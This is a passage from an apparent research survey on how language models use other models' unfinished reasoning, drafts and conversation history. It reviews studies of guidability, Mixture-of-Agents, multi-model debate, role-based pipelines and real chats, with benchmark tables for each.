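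The coding scores look much better, at 20.9% to 47.3% on the shared problems. To see where these scores came from, Li and Goyal made the models answer right after the guiding text, without further reasoning. Seven models solved an average of 40.6% of the problems each had failed, compared with 46.7% when they could go on reasoning. Most of the score therefore came from what the guide had already worked out. OpenThinker3-1.5B was an exception. Given the first fifth of the guide's reasoning, it solved 10.4% when it had to answer at once and 29.4% when it could continue.

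### What training changes

The 15 models differ in many ways, so Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models to find out what affects recovery. They first varied the teacher, the model whose written solutions the student learns to imitate. Students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than students of QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, even though their benchmark scores were similar. Every training solution was correct, so the students must have picked up the weakness from the way their teacher reasons.

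Li and Goyal then gave the AM-Thinking students reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for correct answers. Recoverability rose by 15 to 29 points, which closed the gap with the other students, and guidability rose by about 8 points. They suggest, but have not tested, that reinforcement learning lets a model practise recovering from its own mistakes, whereas imitation only shows it successful solutions.

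They also compared training sets of about 8,000 examples with selected sets of 600 or 800. Training on the small sets did not always make recovery worse, but recovery varied widely between versions of a model with almost the same benchmark score. A developer who picked a version by its benchmark score could therefore get one that recovers well or one that recovers badly.

Models may also make better use of a stronger model if they are trained to request its output. *RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to pause mid-solution and request a chosen number of tokens from Qwen3-8B. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 42.5% before training, 44.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 49.5% with the requests, although the larger model generated only about 1% of the tokens. These benchmarks include many problems that the small model could already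 solve, so the gain is not directly comparable with guidability.

### Drafts that ran out of space

Huang and Liu (2026), in *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, studied unfinished attempts at mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, tried 800 problems with its hidden reasoning switched off. On 198 of them, it reached its 1,024-token limit without giving a final answer.

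A new call then received the question, with or without the unfinished draft, and with or without four candidate answers, one of which was correct. It always had to reply with one line giving the final value. Huang and Liu repeated the test as a handoff between different models, with a DeepSeek model reading Qwen's drafts.

| Given to the new call | Correct of 198, Qwen3.5-4B | Correct of 198, DeepSeek |
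|---|---|---|
| Question only | 18 (9.1%) | 54 (27.3%) |
| Question and draft | 67 (33.8%) | 96 (48.5%) |
| Question and candidates | 92 (46.5%) | 137 (69.2%) |
| Question, draft and candidates | 118 (59.6%) | 156 (78.8%) |

With the candidates present, adding the draft corrected 39 of Qwen's wrong answers and made 13 of its correct answers wrong, a net gain of 13.1 points. For DeepSeek, it corrected 32 and made 13 wrong, a net gain of 9.6 points. An unfinished draft can therefore help another model as well as the model that wrote it.

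Without the candidate answers, the draft helped more, raising accuracy by 24.7 points for Qwen and 21.2 for DeepSeek. The benefits overlap because a model can sometimes find the right answer with either the draft or the candidates. Adding the candidates to the draft changed 56 of Qwen's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, but someone working on an open problem wouldn't have a list that is sure to include the answer.

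The new call had only 32 tokens for its answer, which favours any draft. Few of these problems can be solved in one line, so a model given only the question has almost no chance to do the work that the draft has already done. Huang and Liu raised the limit to 256 tokens and got exactly the same number of correct answers, but they kept the instruction to write a single line without any derivation. The experiment therefore shows that an unfinished draft is better than almost no work, but not that a second call should read the draft instead of starting again with a full allowance of tokens. İşcan's programming tests did allow full new attempts, and small models did much better in them when they weren't shown their failed programs.

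Unfinished reasoning can also be worse than none. In a test of tight token budgets, *Broken Chains* (2026) reports a case in which Gemini solved 67% of AIME problems when it answered without reasoning and 17% when its own reasoning was cut short.

### Which part of a draft to keep

Huang and Liu also shortened the drafts to roughly 580 tokens, keeping either the beginning or the end. With the candidates present, Qwen answered 118 problems correctly with the full draft, 116 with only the end, 96 with only the beginning and 92 with no draft. Keeping the end instead of the beginning changed 37 answers from wrong to right and 17 from right to wrong.

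The end of a solution is more likely than the beginning to contain its result. A simple text search found the correct value in 83 of the 198 endings and 58 of the beginnings. Some of these matches are accidental, such as the same number appearing in an exponent, so these counts can't be used to measure how much of the advantage comes from copying. The ending may also contain the equations closest to the solution.

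A larger experiment also found that a model can do without the beginning of another model's reasoning. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) stopped seven reasoning models after 1,500 tokens and passed their work to Jev, a model that chooses among given options without writing any text. On the questions where the limit cut the reasoning short, Jev scored 65.0% with roughly the last 1,000 tokens and 64.8% with all of it. This is a mild test because those tokens were two thirds of the text.

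### How much context to pass

A pipeline can also pass on too little context. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that translate a question into English, reason in English and translate the answer back. In the standard version, the last step receives only the English answer. One Malay question asked what people usually eat first when they break their fast in Ramadan. The English answer was "dates", and the last step translated it as calendar dates. When it also received the original question, the English question and the reasoning, it used the word for the fruit.

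The researchers compared the two versions with three models on ten benchmarks, using the same model for every step. The fuller context gave significantly better results in 18 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, and significantly worse results in two. Results improved most consistently on open-ended questions. When GPT-5.4-mini judged 300 pairs of open-ended answers, it rated the answer from the version with more context better in 36% of pairs, the answer from the standard version better in 16%, and the rest as ties.

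On multiple-choice and mathematics questions, the changes ranged from a gain of 9.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems to a loss of 3.7 points for GPT-4o-mini on a test of everyday physical knowledge. These results are harder to interpret because an option letter or a number needs no translation, so the standard version had no last step, while the other version had an extra chance to solve the problem.

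Passing only the original question and the English answer worked better than passing the full context on three of the four open-ended benchmarks for Mistral-7B and on two for Llama-3.1-8B. Passing the reasoning and the answer without the original question helped little and sometimes did harm. The original question is also the easiest part to preserve, and unlike the reasoning, it can't contain an upstream model's mistake.

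In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), a stronger coding model took over a weaker one's unfinished work along with its complete history. The handoff recovered less than half of the difference in quality between the two models. For example, if the weaker model alone would have scored 40 and the stronger one 60, the handoff would have scored below 50. With Claude models, discarding the work and letting the stronger model start again was more accurate, and it was cheaper even including the cost of the abandoned attempt.

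*AgentBaton* (2026) also found that the best method depends on the direction of the handoff. When a weaker model handed over to a stronger one, leaving the history in a log file was generally at least as accurate as putting it in the context, and usually cost much less. When a stronger model handed over to a weaker one, putting the full history in the context worked better for two of the three strong models. Results for the third, GPT-5.6 Sol, were mixed, perhaps because its full reasoning is hidden.

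A summary can't pass on what the model writing it hasn't yet worked out. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on discovering the rules of unfamiliar worlds, and all six did worse when they handed over their work through notes. Most of the loss came from repeatedly compressing the notes. Every model scored at least 4.61 out of 5 with notes written by the worlds' designer, so the receiving models could use good notes.

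### Why the results differ

The effect on accuracy depends largely on whether the text already contains the answer and whether the downstream model may continue the reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied both. Three stronger models solved problems, and four weaker models received the beginning of that reasoning, in portions that grew by a tenth at a time. The weaker models either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first.

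With the complete reasoning, the weaker models came within 0.2 points of the stronger ones on AIME problems, although they solved only 16% to 46% on their own. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the text contained the answer, but when they could continue the reasoning, 88.1% came earlier. The partial reasoning therefore helped mainly when a model could continue it. Some of these early correct answers may be luck, because each model got a new attempt at each length of partial reasoning.

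This looks more encouraging than Li and Goyal's guidability results, probably mainly because of the choice of problems. Li and Goyal removed every problem that a model could solve regularly, which left few where a hint would be enough. *Reasoning that Travels* tested its weaker models on the whole range. Even among problems these models had failed without help, it found 494 cases in which they succeeded when given partial reasoning that did not include the answer. About half of these texts gave a general approach and half gave intermediate results.

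These models easily used another model's complete reasoning, which also contrasts with Ning and colleagues' results, where GPT-4o-mini rejected many of Gemini Flash's correct answers. Ning and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to look for errors in a short draft, while these models received the full reasoning as if it were their own. A placement that makes bad reasoning harder to reject may also make good reasoning easier to use, but no experiment here directly compares the two placements.

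However, handing off unfinished reasoning does not always preserve accuracy. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), Gemma-3-1B continued a larger Gemma model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 42% when it received the first quarter of the reasoning and 55% when it received three quarters, both below the results without a handoff.

The content of the reasoning matters more than its presence. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models growing portions of its own reasoning on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and made it answer immediately. The complete reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 33 points over the question alone. Random tokens of the same length changed it by no more than about 4 points. The effect of reasoning about a different question ranged from a gain of 3 points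 to a loss of 18, which fits the harm in Li and Goyal's recoverability test.

Ballon and colleagues took reasoning that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave part of it to another, usually stronger, model. On GPQA Diamond, when given the first fifth of the reasoning, the second model was right in 21% to 34% of cases if it answered immediately and in 43% to 68% if it could continue reasoning. With four fifths, these ranges fell to 16% to 25% and 26% to 50%. A long wrong start seems harder to recover from than a short one, although the questions on which the first model was still wrong after four fifths of its reasoning were probably also harder.

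Finally, a downstream model may not need the partial reasoning. In the experiment by Wang, Xue and colleagues, Jev answered 75.8% of questions correctly on average when it read reasoning that stopped after 1,500 tokens, compared with 71.7% when the reasoning models answered themselves at that point. But Jev scored 68.0% from the questions alone. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 78.3% without any reasoning, while the reasoning models scored 72.9% after 1,500 tokens. Much of the apparent benefit of passing reasoning to Jev on that benchmark therefore comes from Jev solving the questions itself, which is the re-solving effect.

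## Comparisons of whole systems in which models read each other's answers

Most of the experiments so far give one model one draft under controlled conditions. A working system often collects several natural drafts, some right and some wrong, and may add rounds of debate or a final vote. Comparing such a system with a single model shows the net effect but doesn't establish that exchanging drafts caused it, because the system also makes more attempts at each question and uses different prompts and usually several times as much computation.

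### Mixture-of-Agents

Wang and colleagues made the most influential case for sharing drafts. They reported in 2024 that each of six models wrote higher-rated responses after reading the other models' answers, even when those answers were worse than what it could write alone. They called this effect the "collaborativeness" of language models and built the layered Mixture-of-Agents system to use it.

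In the full three-layer system, two layers of six models are followed by a single aggregator, so each request takes 13 model calls.

The ratings are win rates on 805 requests, corrected for length because automated judges tend to favour long responses. The table shows them in percent for the two-layer version. The solo figure for dbrx-instruct comes from *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later reply to the paper.

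| Model | Alone | As aggregator of drafts from all six | As the only source of drafts for Qwen1.5-110B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-8x22B | 51.3 | 52.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6 | 59.3 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.4 | 45.0 | 60.6 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 30.9 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| dbrx-instruct | 25.4 | 41.5 | 55.1 |

Every model did better with the six drafts than alone, as Wang and colleagues claim. But when Llama-3-70B, Mixtral or dbrx-instruct was the aggregator, the result was worse than the 51.3% that WizardLM, which wrote one of the drafts, scored alone.

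The last column helps to separate the benefit of reading other models' drafts from the benefit of reading several drafts at all. Qwen1.5-110B's score rose from 43.9% to 56.7% when it read drafts it had written itself. Drafts from three of the four weaker models raised its score slightly less, and drafts from the fourth, Llama-3-70B, raised it more. So Qwen could have got most of the gain from weaker models' drafts by reading its own instead.

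Qwen scored 63.8% with WizardLM's drafts, higher than with drafts from all six models. Wang et al. still concluded that diverse drafts work better than drafts from one model. They tested this by comparing the six models with a single source that scored 56.7%, apparently Qwen1.5-110B, rather than with WizardLM.

One of their examples shows how an aggregator can improve on its own draft. A user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". Qwen's draft described the musical style, Llama's explained that the song was a collaboration with Carlos Santana, and WizardLM's added that it spent 12 weeks at the top of the US chart. Qwen then wrote a response with all three points. The judge's preference score was 0.99 for the combined response, compared with 0.35 for Qwen's draft and 0.99 for WizardLM's.

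A gain of this kind may not carry over to accuracy. An aggregator can merge facts from several drafts into one reply about a song, but when the drafts disagree about a multiple-choice question, it has to choose one option. The gain also depends on the length correction. Without it, the full three-layer system had a win rate of 59.8%, below the 62.3% of WizardLM alone.

### One strong model or a mixture

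Li and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from mixing models. They kept Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator but replaced the six models' drafts with six samples from WizardLM, the strongest of those models. This arrangement, which they call Self-MoA, had a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixture.

They also measured accuracy, using three smaller models with different strengths. Qwen2-7B was the best of the three on MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on CRUXEval, and Qwen2-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. They tried 13 mixtures of six drafts, with Qwen2-7B as the aggregator. These are the percentages of correct answers:

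| Test | Best single model, one answer | Best of 13 mixtures | Six drafts from the best model, read by Qwen2-7B | Six drafts from the best model, read by the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| CRUXEval | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| MATH | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 | 69.8 |

On CRUXEval and MATH, all 13 mixtures were less accurate than a single answer from the best model, though they usually beat the average of their members. For example, a mixture with two drafts from each of three models scored 64.4% on MATH, while the models averaged 59.1% and the best scored 69.6%.

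A model that read six drafts from the best model scored higher than one that read any mixture of drafts from different models. But it scored at most about 3 points higher than a single answer from the best model, and almost no higher on MATH. The main comparison does not include a majority vote over the same six drafts, so it's unclear how much of this small gain required a model to read them.

Li and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between quality and diversity. Adding different models makes the drafts more varied, which helps, but it usually also lowers their average accuracy, which hurts. To compare the two effects, they varied the mixture and the randomness of the models' answers, and fitted

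accuracy of the system = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

Quality is the average accuracy of the models that wrote the drafts. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different responses a set contains. Both are measured in standard deviations so that α and β can be compared.

| Test | α (quality) | β (diversity) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| CRUXEval | 4.5 | 1.4 |
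| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Quality mattered more than diversity on all three tests, although diversity also helped. The fit explains about 70% to 75% of the variation between mixtures. The fitted coefficients depend on the range of mixtures in the experiment. If the models were nearly equal in ability, quality would vary little and diversity would explain more of the differences.

Mixing models did give higher accuracy in some cases. When questions came from all three tests and the system had no information about which test each came from, two mixtures scored 59.9% and 60.0%, against 59.7% for six drafts from DeepSeek-Coder, the best model overall. But using drafts from the best model for each test would have given 62.7%, a far larger gain than mixing produced. Another experiment started with a system that combined 30 samples from Qwen2-7B on MMLU-Redux. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which is about equally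 accurate, raised accuracy by around 2 points, while adding the weaker DeepSeek-Coder lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Despite its name, Self-MoA often gives the drafts to a different model from the one that wrote them. Qwen2-7B scored 69.0% on MMLU-Redux after reading six of its own drafts and 71.3% after reading six from Llama-3.1-8B, although the two models scored within 0.3 points of each other on their own. This is evidence for passing drafts between models, but the experiments also provide evidence against including weak sources for variety.

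### Debate among unequal models

An aggregator reads the drafts once, but in a debate the models also revise their own answers. Wynn and colleagues tested debate among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three models of very different ability. Groups of three answered independently, read one another's solutions and revised their answers over two rounds. The researchers took a majority vote before and after the debate, so the difference measures the effect of the exchange separately from the benefit of voting. Each figure averages five runs of 100 questions.

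GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K. The groups scored as follows, in percent:

| Group | MMLU, vote before → after debate | GSM8K, vote before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
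| 1 of each | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

Debate lowered the score in 21 of the 30 comparisons (ten groups on three sets of questions) and raised it in nine. It lowered every group's score on CommonSenseQA, by 0.8 to 8.0 points, but raised the score for six of the ten groups on GSM8K. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, which is typically about 2 points for each score.

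The gains from debate are less impressive when the groups are compared with GPT-4o-mini alone. When GPT-4o-mini was grouped with two Llama models on GSM8K, debate scored 4.4 points higher than the first vote but still slightly below GPT-4o-mini alone. Debate had mostly recovered the accuracy lost by letting two weaker models outvote GPT-4o-mini. With two Mistral models on MMLU, the group's final score was 24 points below GPT-4o-mini's solo score. The first vote accounted for about 17 of those points, and debate for the other 7.

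Five of the groups combined GPT-4o-mini with at least one weaker model, which gives 15 results on the three sets of questions. Only one was higher than GPT-4o-mini's solo score: 94.6% against 93.2% on GSM8K, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither voting nor debating with the weaker models was worthwhile here for someone who already has the strongest model.

Wynn and colleagues also counted the times individual models changed their answers, and found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in the group agreed with it. Some models that kept a correct answer through the first round gave it up in the second.

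### Following the majority

Following a majority can improve a model's accuracy, depending on how accurate each model is. Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent mistakes. When one disagrees with the other two, the two are right 80% of the time, so the lone model should usually switch. But if the lone model is right 95% of the time and the others 60%, it is right in 89% of the cases where both others disagree with it, and switching would lower its accuracy. The majority is even less reliable if its members tend to make the same mistakes.

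In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles to study how models respond to a majority. Each puzzle has several players, who may be knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) or spies (who may do either). The models must work out each player's role from the players' statements. Each model first assigns all the roles independently. The models then discuss one player at a time, and after each discussion each model may change the role it assigned to that player. A majority vote settles each role, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 breaks ties.

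A model that began in a correct majority ended with the correct answer in more than 97% of cases. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected its answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but in one of the teams the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%. Reversals of a wrong majority were fairly rare, but they were the changes most strongly associated with a correct final answer.

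The debates as a whole improved accuracy enormously:

| Players in the puzzle | Team vote, before → after | Average model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% → 69.3% | 35.3% → 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% → 46.7% | 27.1% → 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% → 36.0% | 22.7% → 44.9% |

These are among the largest gains in any study of debate, but they don't show that a team beats its best member. The vote was a weak baseline because it did worse than the average model before and after the debate. In a team of three, an average of 22.7% could mean that one model solved 68% of the puzzles and the others solved none. Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest model in a team limits the team's performance.

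The debate also made the models work through the puzzle player by player, with a chance to revise at every step. A single model that went through the same steps might have improved a lot without reading another model's arguments. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the exchange.

Another result seems to show that strong models are worse at helping their teammates. In the eight-player puzzles, GPT-5-mini's teammates reached the correct answer in 80% of cases after it made good arguments, compared with 93% for teammates of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged which arguments were good. Wu and colleagues suggest that weak models can't recognize a good argument.

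A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, is that the weaker speaker, GPT-4.1-mini, had better listeners. Its teammates were Qwen-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5-mini's were Qwen-Flash and the weak Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing whether the speaker matters would require having the same models read arguments from both speakers.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested debate on a simpler task. Small models read a question, the reference answer and a student's solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, three models gave independent verdicts, then criticized and refined them for up to five rounds, stopping if they all agreed. Each result covers 64,824 verdicts, so even small differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

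| Debaters | Strongest member alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, three copies | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, three copies | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.0% | 83.9% |

Three other debates, each among copies of one very small model, also lowered accuracy, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Both groups that mixed different models were less accurate than their strongest member but slightly more accurate than their members' average.

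When the three copies of Qwen3-4B initially disagreed, wrong arguments led a correct copy to change its answer in 35% to 40% of cases. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points overall, because debates ended at once when all three copies agreed, and some of the changes in the remaining cases were from wrong answers to right ones.

The models in these debates had little useful information to exchange, because each already had the reference answer. In a debate about an unsolved problem, a model could contribute a missing fact or step. Voting didn't help much here either. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten three-judge combinations of their five best judges, and the best combination scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. We would expect this if the judges mostly make the same mistakes.

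### Equal computing budgets

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used 23 small models to test debates in which three models each answer a question three times. It compared these debates with one answer from a single model and with a majority vote over nine independent answers, the same number that a debate produces. Debate beat the single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonSenseQA. It did not beat the nine-answer vote on any task, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' earlier result.

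In these debates, models changed wrong answers to right ones more often than right answers to wrong ones, unlike in the experiments of Wynn and colleagues. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Most of the corrections came in the first exchange. Even so, a vote among independent answers did at least as well with the same amount of computation.

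The 63.7% is not directly comparable to the low correction rates in the logic puzzles. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* counts how often a team's majority changed, while Wu and colleagues count how often an individual model within a wrong majority ended with the right answer. The tasks and models also differ.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite result on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. At a comparable computing budget, debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency (a vote over one model's repeated answers), and Mixture-of-Agents scored 2.7 points higher. Having one model revise its own answer was less accurate than a single attempt, even though it used more computation.

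Mixture-of-Agents can draw on several different models, while self-consistency uses only one. Some of the 2.7 points may therefore come from the extra models' knowledge, which a simple vote among the same models could also use. Extra knowledge can't explain a gain for debate among copies of one model, so reading other answers may itself help on these questions, though the advantage is small either way.

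Results also depend on how researchers define an equal budget. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation that matched methods by number of queries, by tokens and by cost. Under these controls, simple self-consistency could beat more elaborate methods, and debate could do worse than methods it had seemed to beat.

*PACE* compares Tran and Kiela's results with a study of agents that edit code and work in a terminal, which matched systems on iterations rather than thinking tokens. That study found that multi-agent systems offer limited gains when a single agent is already capable, and attributed this to coordination overhead and the spread of errors. In Tran and Kiela's question-answering tests, the single model was competitive with debate whether its starting accuracy was high or low.

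A multi-model system can beat a single model much more easily when it has a larger budget. *Are Two Minds Better Than One?* (Stănescu, Chiper and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on 30 tasks each. The same model either answered once or played two roles and then combined the results. The two-role method improved accuracy by about 10%, but it used three calls instead of one and three to four times as many tokens. Each call was limited to 300 tokens, so the single answer also had much less room for reasoning. With only 30 tasks, the gain may be just a few more correct answers.

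A model's solo accuracy also does not determine how well it works in a debate. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) found that debate generally beat single models on questions about images. But debate with Pixtral in every role was less accurate than Pixtral alone on two of the three benchmarks. On one of these, Claude alone was less accurate than Pixtral alone, but Claude was more accurate than Pixtral in one form of debate and less accurate in another.

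Most of these systems use models that are small or at least a year old. In Xiang and colleagues' code-review test, no pipeline using the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, solved more problems than Claude alone.

### Planners, executors and critics

Many practical systems give the models different roles and run them in sequence. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) studied pipelines in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task after seeing that proposal, and a critic reviews the result. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and a Claude model, listed as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the description of the setup but as Claude Sonnet 4 in the results.

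Barrak tested two kinds of handoff. In the simple version, each model received the question and the current answer, and replied with only an option letter. The structured version had defined roles and a consistent format, and the critic saw both earlier answers. All the questions were multiple-choice, with 263 from AGIEval (a collection of standardized exams), 127 from PythonIO (a programming set), and 283 from LogiQA (a logic test).

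For the pipelines, each cell shows accuracy with the simple handoff and then with the structured one, in percent:

| System | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 92.4 | 99.2 | 84.5 |
| Claude alone | 58.2 | 53.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43.7 | 69.3 | 67.5 |
| Gemini in all three roles | 91.6 → 93.5 | 99.2 → 99.2 | 81.3 → 85.2 |
| Claude in all three roles | 89.0 → 89.7 | 61.4 → 97.6 | 79.6 → 79.5 |
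| GPT-4o in all three roles | 57.4 → 77.2 | 73.2 → 89.0 | 71.5 → 71.4 |
| GPT-4o → Claude → Gemini | 81.4 → 90.9 | 99.2 → 99.2 | 79.6 → 80.6 |
| Gemini → Claude → GPT-4o | 87.1 → 92.4 | 71.7 → 99.2 | 81.3 → 83.7 |

The structured pipelines look much better than Claude or GPT-4o alone, but not much better than Gemini alone. Using Gemini in all three roles produced five more correct answers out of 673 than using it once. No pipeline of different models clearly beat Gemini alone on any test. The one possible exception used Gemini twice and then GPT-4o, but the paper gives two different scores for it on LogiQA, 82.3% and 85.5%.

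The simple handoff often lost correct answers. In one pipeline on PythonIO, Gemini went first and had a solo accuracy of 99%, but GPT-4o's final answers were right only 71.7% of the time. That is close to GPT-4o's solo accuracy, as if it had mostly ignored what it received. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini rejected many of Gemini Flash's correct drafts in Ning and colleagues' experiment. With the structured handoff, the PythonIO pipeline reached 99.2%.

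However, better communication explains only part of the advantage of the structured version. The planner sees nothing but the question, so its accuracy should match the model's solo accuracy if the prompts are equivalent. Barrak's error rates show that it often didn't:

| Model and test | Alone | As planner | Structured pipeline with this model in all roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, PythonIO | 69.3% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
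| Claude, PythonIO | 53.5% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude, AGIEval | 58.2% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o, AGIEval | 43.7% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

In the first three rows, nearly all the improvement over the solo score occurs before any model passes on an answer. The planner's prompt or output format must have helped, perhaps by leaving the model room to reason. GPT-4o alone typically took less than a second to answer, which suggests that it wrote little more than an answer letter. Ning and colleagues' scaffold effect raises the same problem, since a change in the prompt can look like a benefit of review. The later steps seem to add much only in the last row, where the same model got two more attempts with its earlier answers in its context.

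Weak drafts may also have harmed a strong final model. On LogiQA, Gemini answered 239 questions correctly alone, but only 228 as the critic in a structured pipeline that began with two weaker models, GPT-4o and Claude. Prompts and chance could account for some of this 11-answer drop. Gemini answered 241 correctly when it also did the earlier steps itself.

Barrak recommends assigning roles according to how often each model repairs or damages an earlier answer. As an executor, Claude had a repair rate of 10.0%, Gemini 1.3% and GPT-4o 2.3%. These rates are shares of all answers, so a model that receives few wrong answers will have a low repair rate however good it is at correcting them. The paper presents the rates as covering all three tests, but the numbers fit only AGIEval.

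If we assume that each planner made about the same number of errors in every pipeline, a rough estimate is that Claude repaired about half of the wrong answers it received, Gemini about 14% and GPT-4o about 8%. Claude still has the highest repair rate, but the comparison is not entirely fair to Gemini. Claude received many of GPT-4o's mistakes, while Gemini received only errors made by Claude or by Gemini itself, probably on harder questions.

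## Evidence from real conversations, peer review and products

The systems compared so far mostly answered benchmark questions. In everyday use, a model may receive another model's text during a conversation. For example, when a user switches models mid-chat, the new model receives the old one's replies, often where its own would normally appear.

### Deleting earlier replies from real chats

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested how much those earlier replies matter. They took 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each and had GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters write new replies to the users' messages from the second exchange on. GPT-4 models had written the original replies in 200 of the conversations, and ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the other 150. The main experiment therefore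 tests how models use other models' replies, although the paper's title refers to their own.

Each model wrote one reply with the full conversation in its context and others with less of it. GPT-5 then compared each reduced-context reply with the full-context one, in random order, and picked a winner or declared a tie, separately for quality and for staying on topic. The table shows how many of the four models had "comparable" results with the shorter and full contexts.

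| What the model could read besides the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Users' messages, with every reply deleted | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" here includes cases in which the shorter context did significantly worse, as long as the confidence intervals of the two win rates were no more than 10 points apart. Even by this loose standard, deleting every reply preserved quality for only one model. Summaries did much better. They often beat the full text and made the new replies about 25% shorter.

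GPT-5 classified 36.4% of users' later messages as new, self-contained requests. For these, deleting the earlier replies made little difference to Qwen3-4B or GPT-5.2, the two models the researchers examined this way. But a self-contained request has no draft in the conversation, so this result is weak evidence about the value of drafts.

Follow-ups are closer to the pipelines in earlier sections, and the old replies helped both models on balance. New replies written without them still won about 40% of the comparisons for Qwen3-4B and about 30% for GPT-5.2. Many follow-ups contain enough instruction for the model to start afresh, such as a request to use Python instead of Java. Others depend on the old reply, as when a user asked for references and then complained that one of them was no good, which a model can't interpret without seeing the list.

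The old replies could also mislead the model. In one conversation, a user asked for a function that divides the text in a data table into segments, and three messages later asked for a different function that takes a plain string. When the model's very long first reply was in its context, it reused nearly all of the old code and never wrote the new function. It did write the new function when a one-sentence summary replaced that reply.

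### Other models' replies and the model's own

In a separate test, Huang, Choshen and colleagues replaced the logged replies in each conversation with the tested model's own. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still wrote better-rated replies with the full history than with the earlier replies deleted, although they stayed on topic about equally well. GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model now did better without the earlier replies. But when the judge, GPT-5, saw only DeepSeek's final answers and not its reasoning, it slightly preferred the answers written with the full history.

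Both of these models had done better with the full history when it contained the logged replies. The simplest explanation is that the replies from GPT-4, Claude and Gemini were useful context and the models' own replies were not. That would fit Ning and colleagues' experiment, in which weak models benefited from strong models' drafts.

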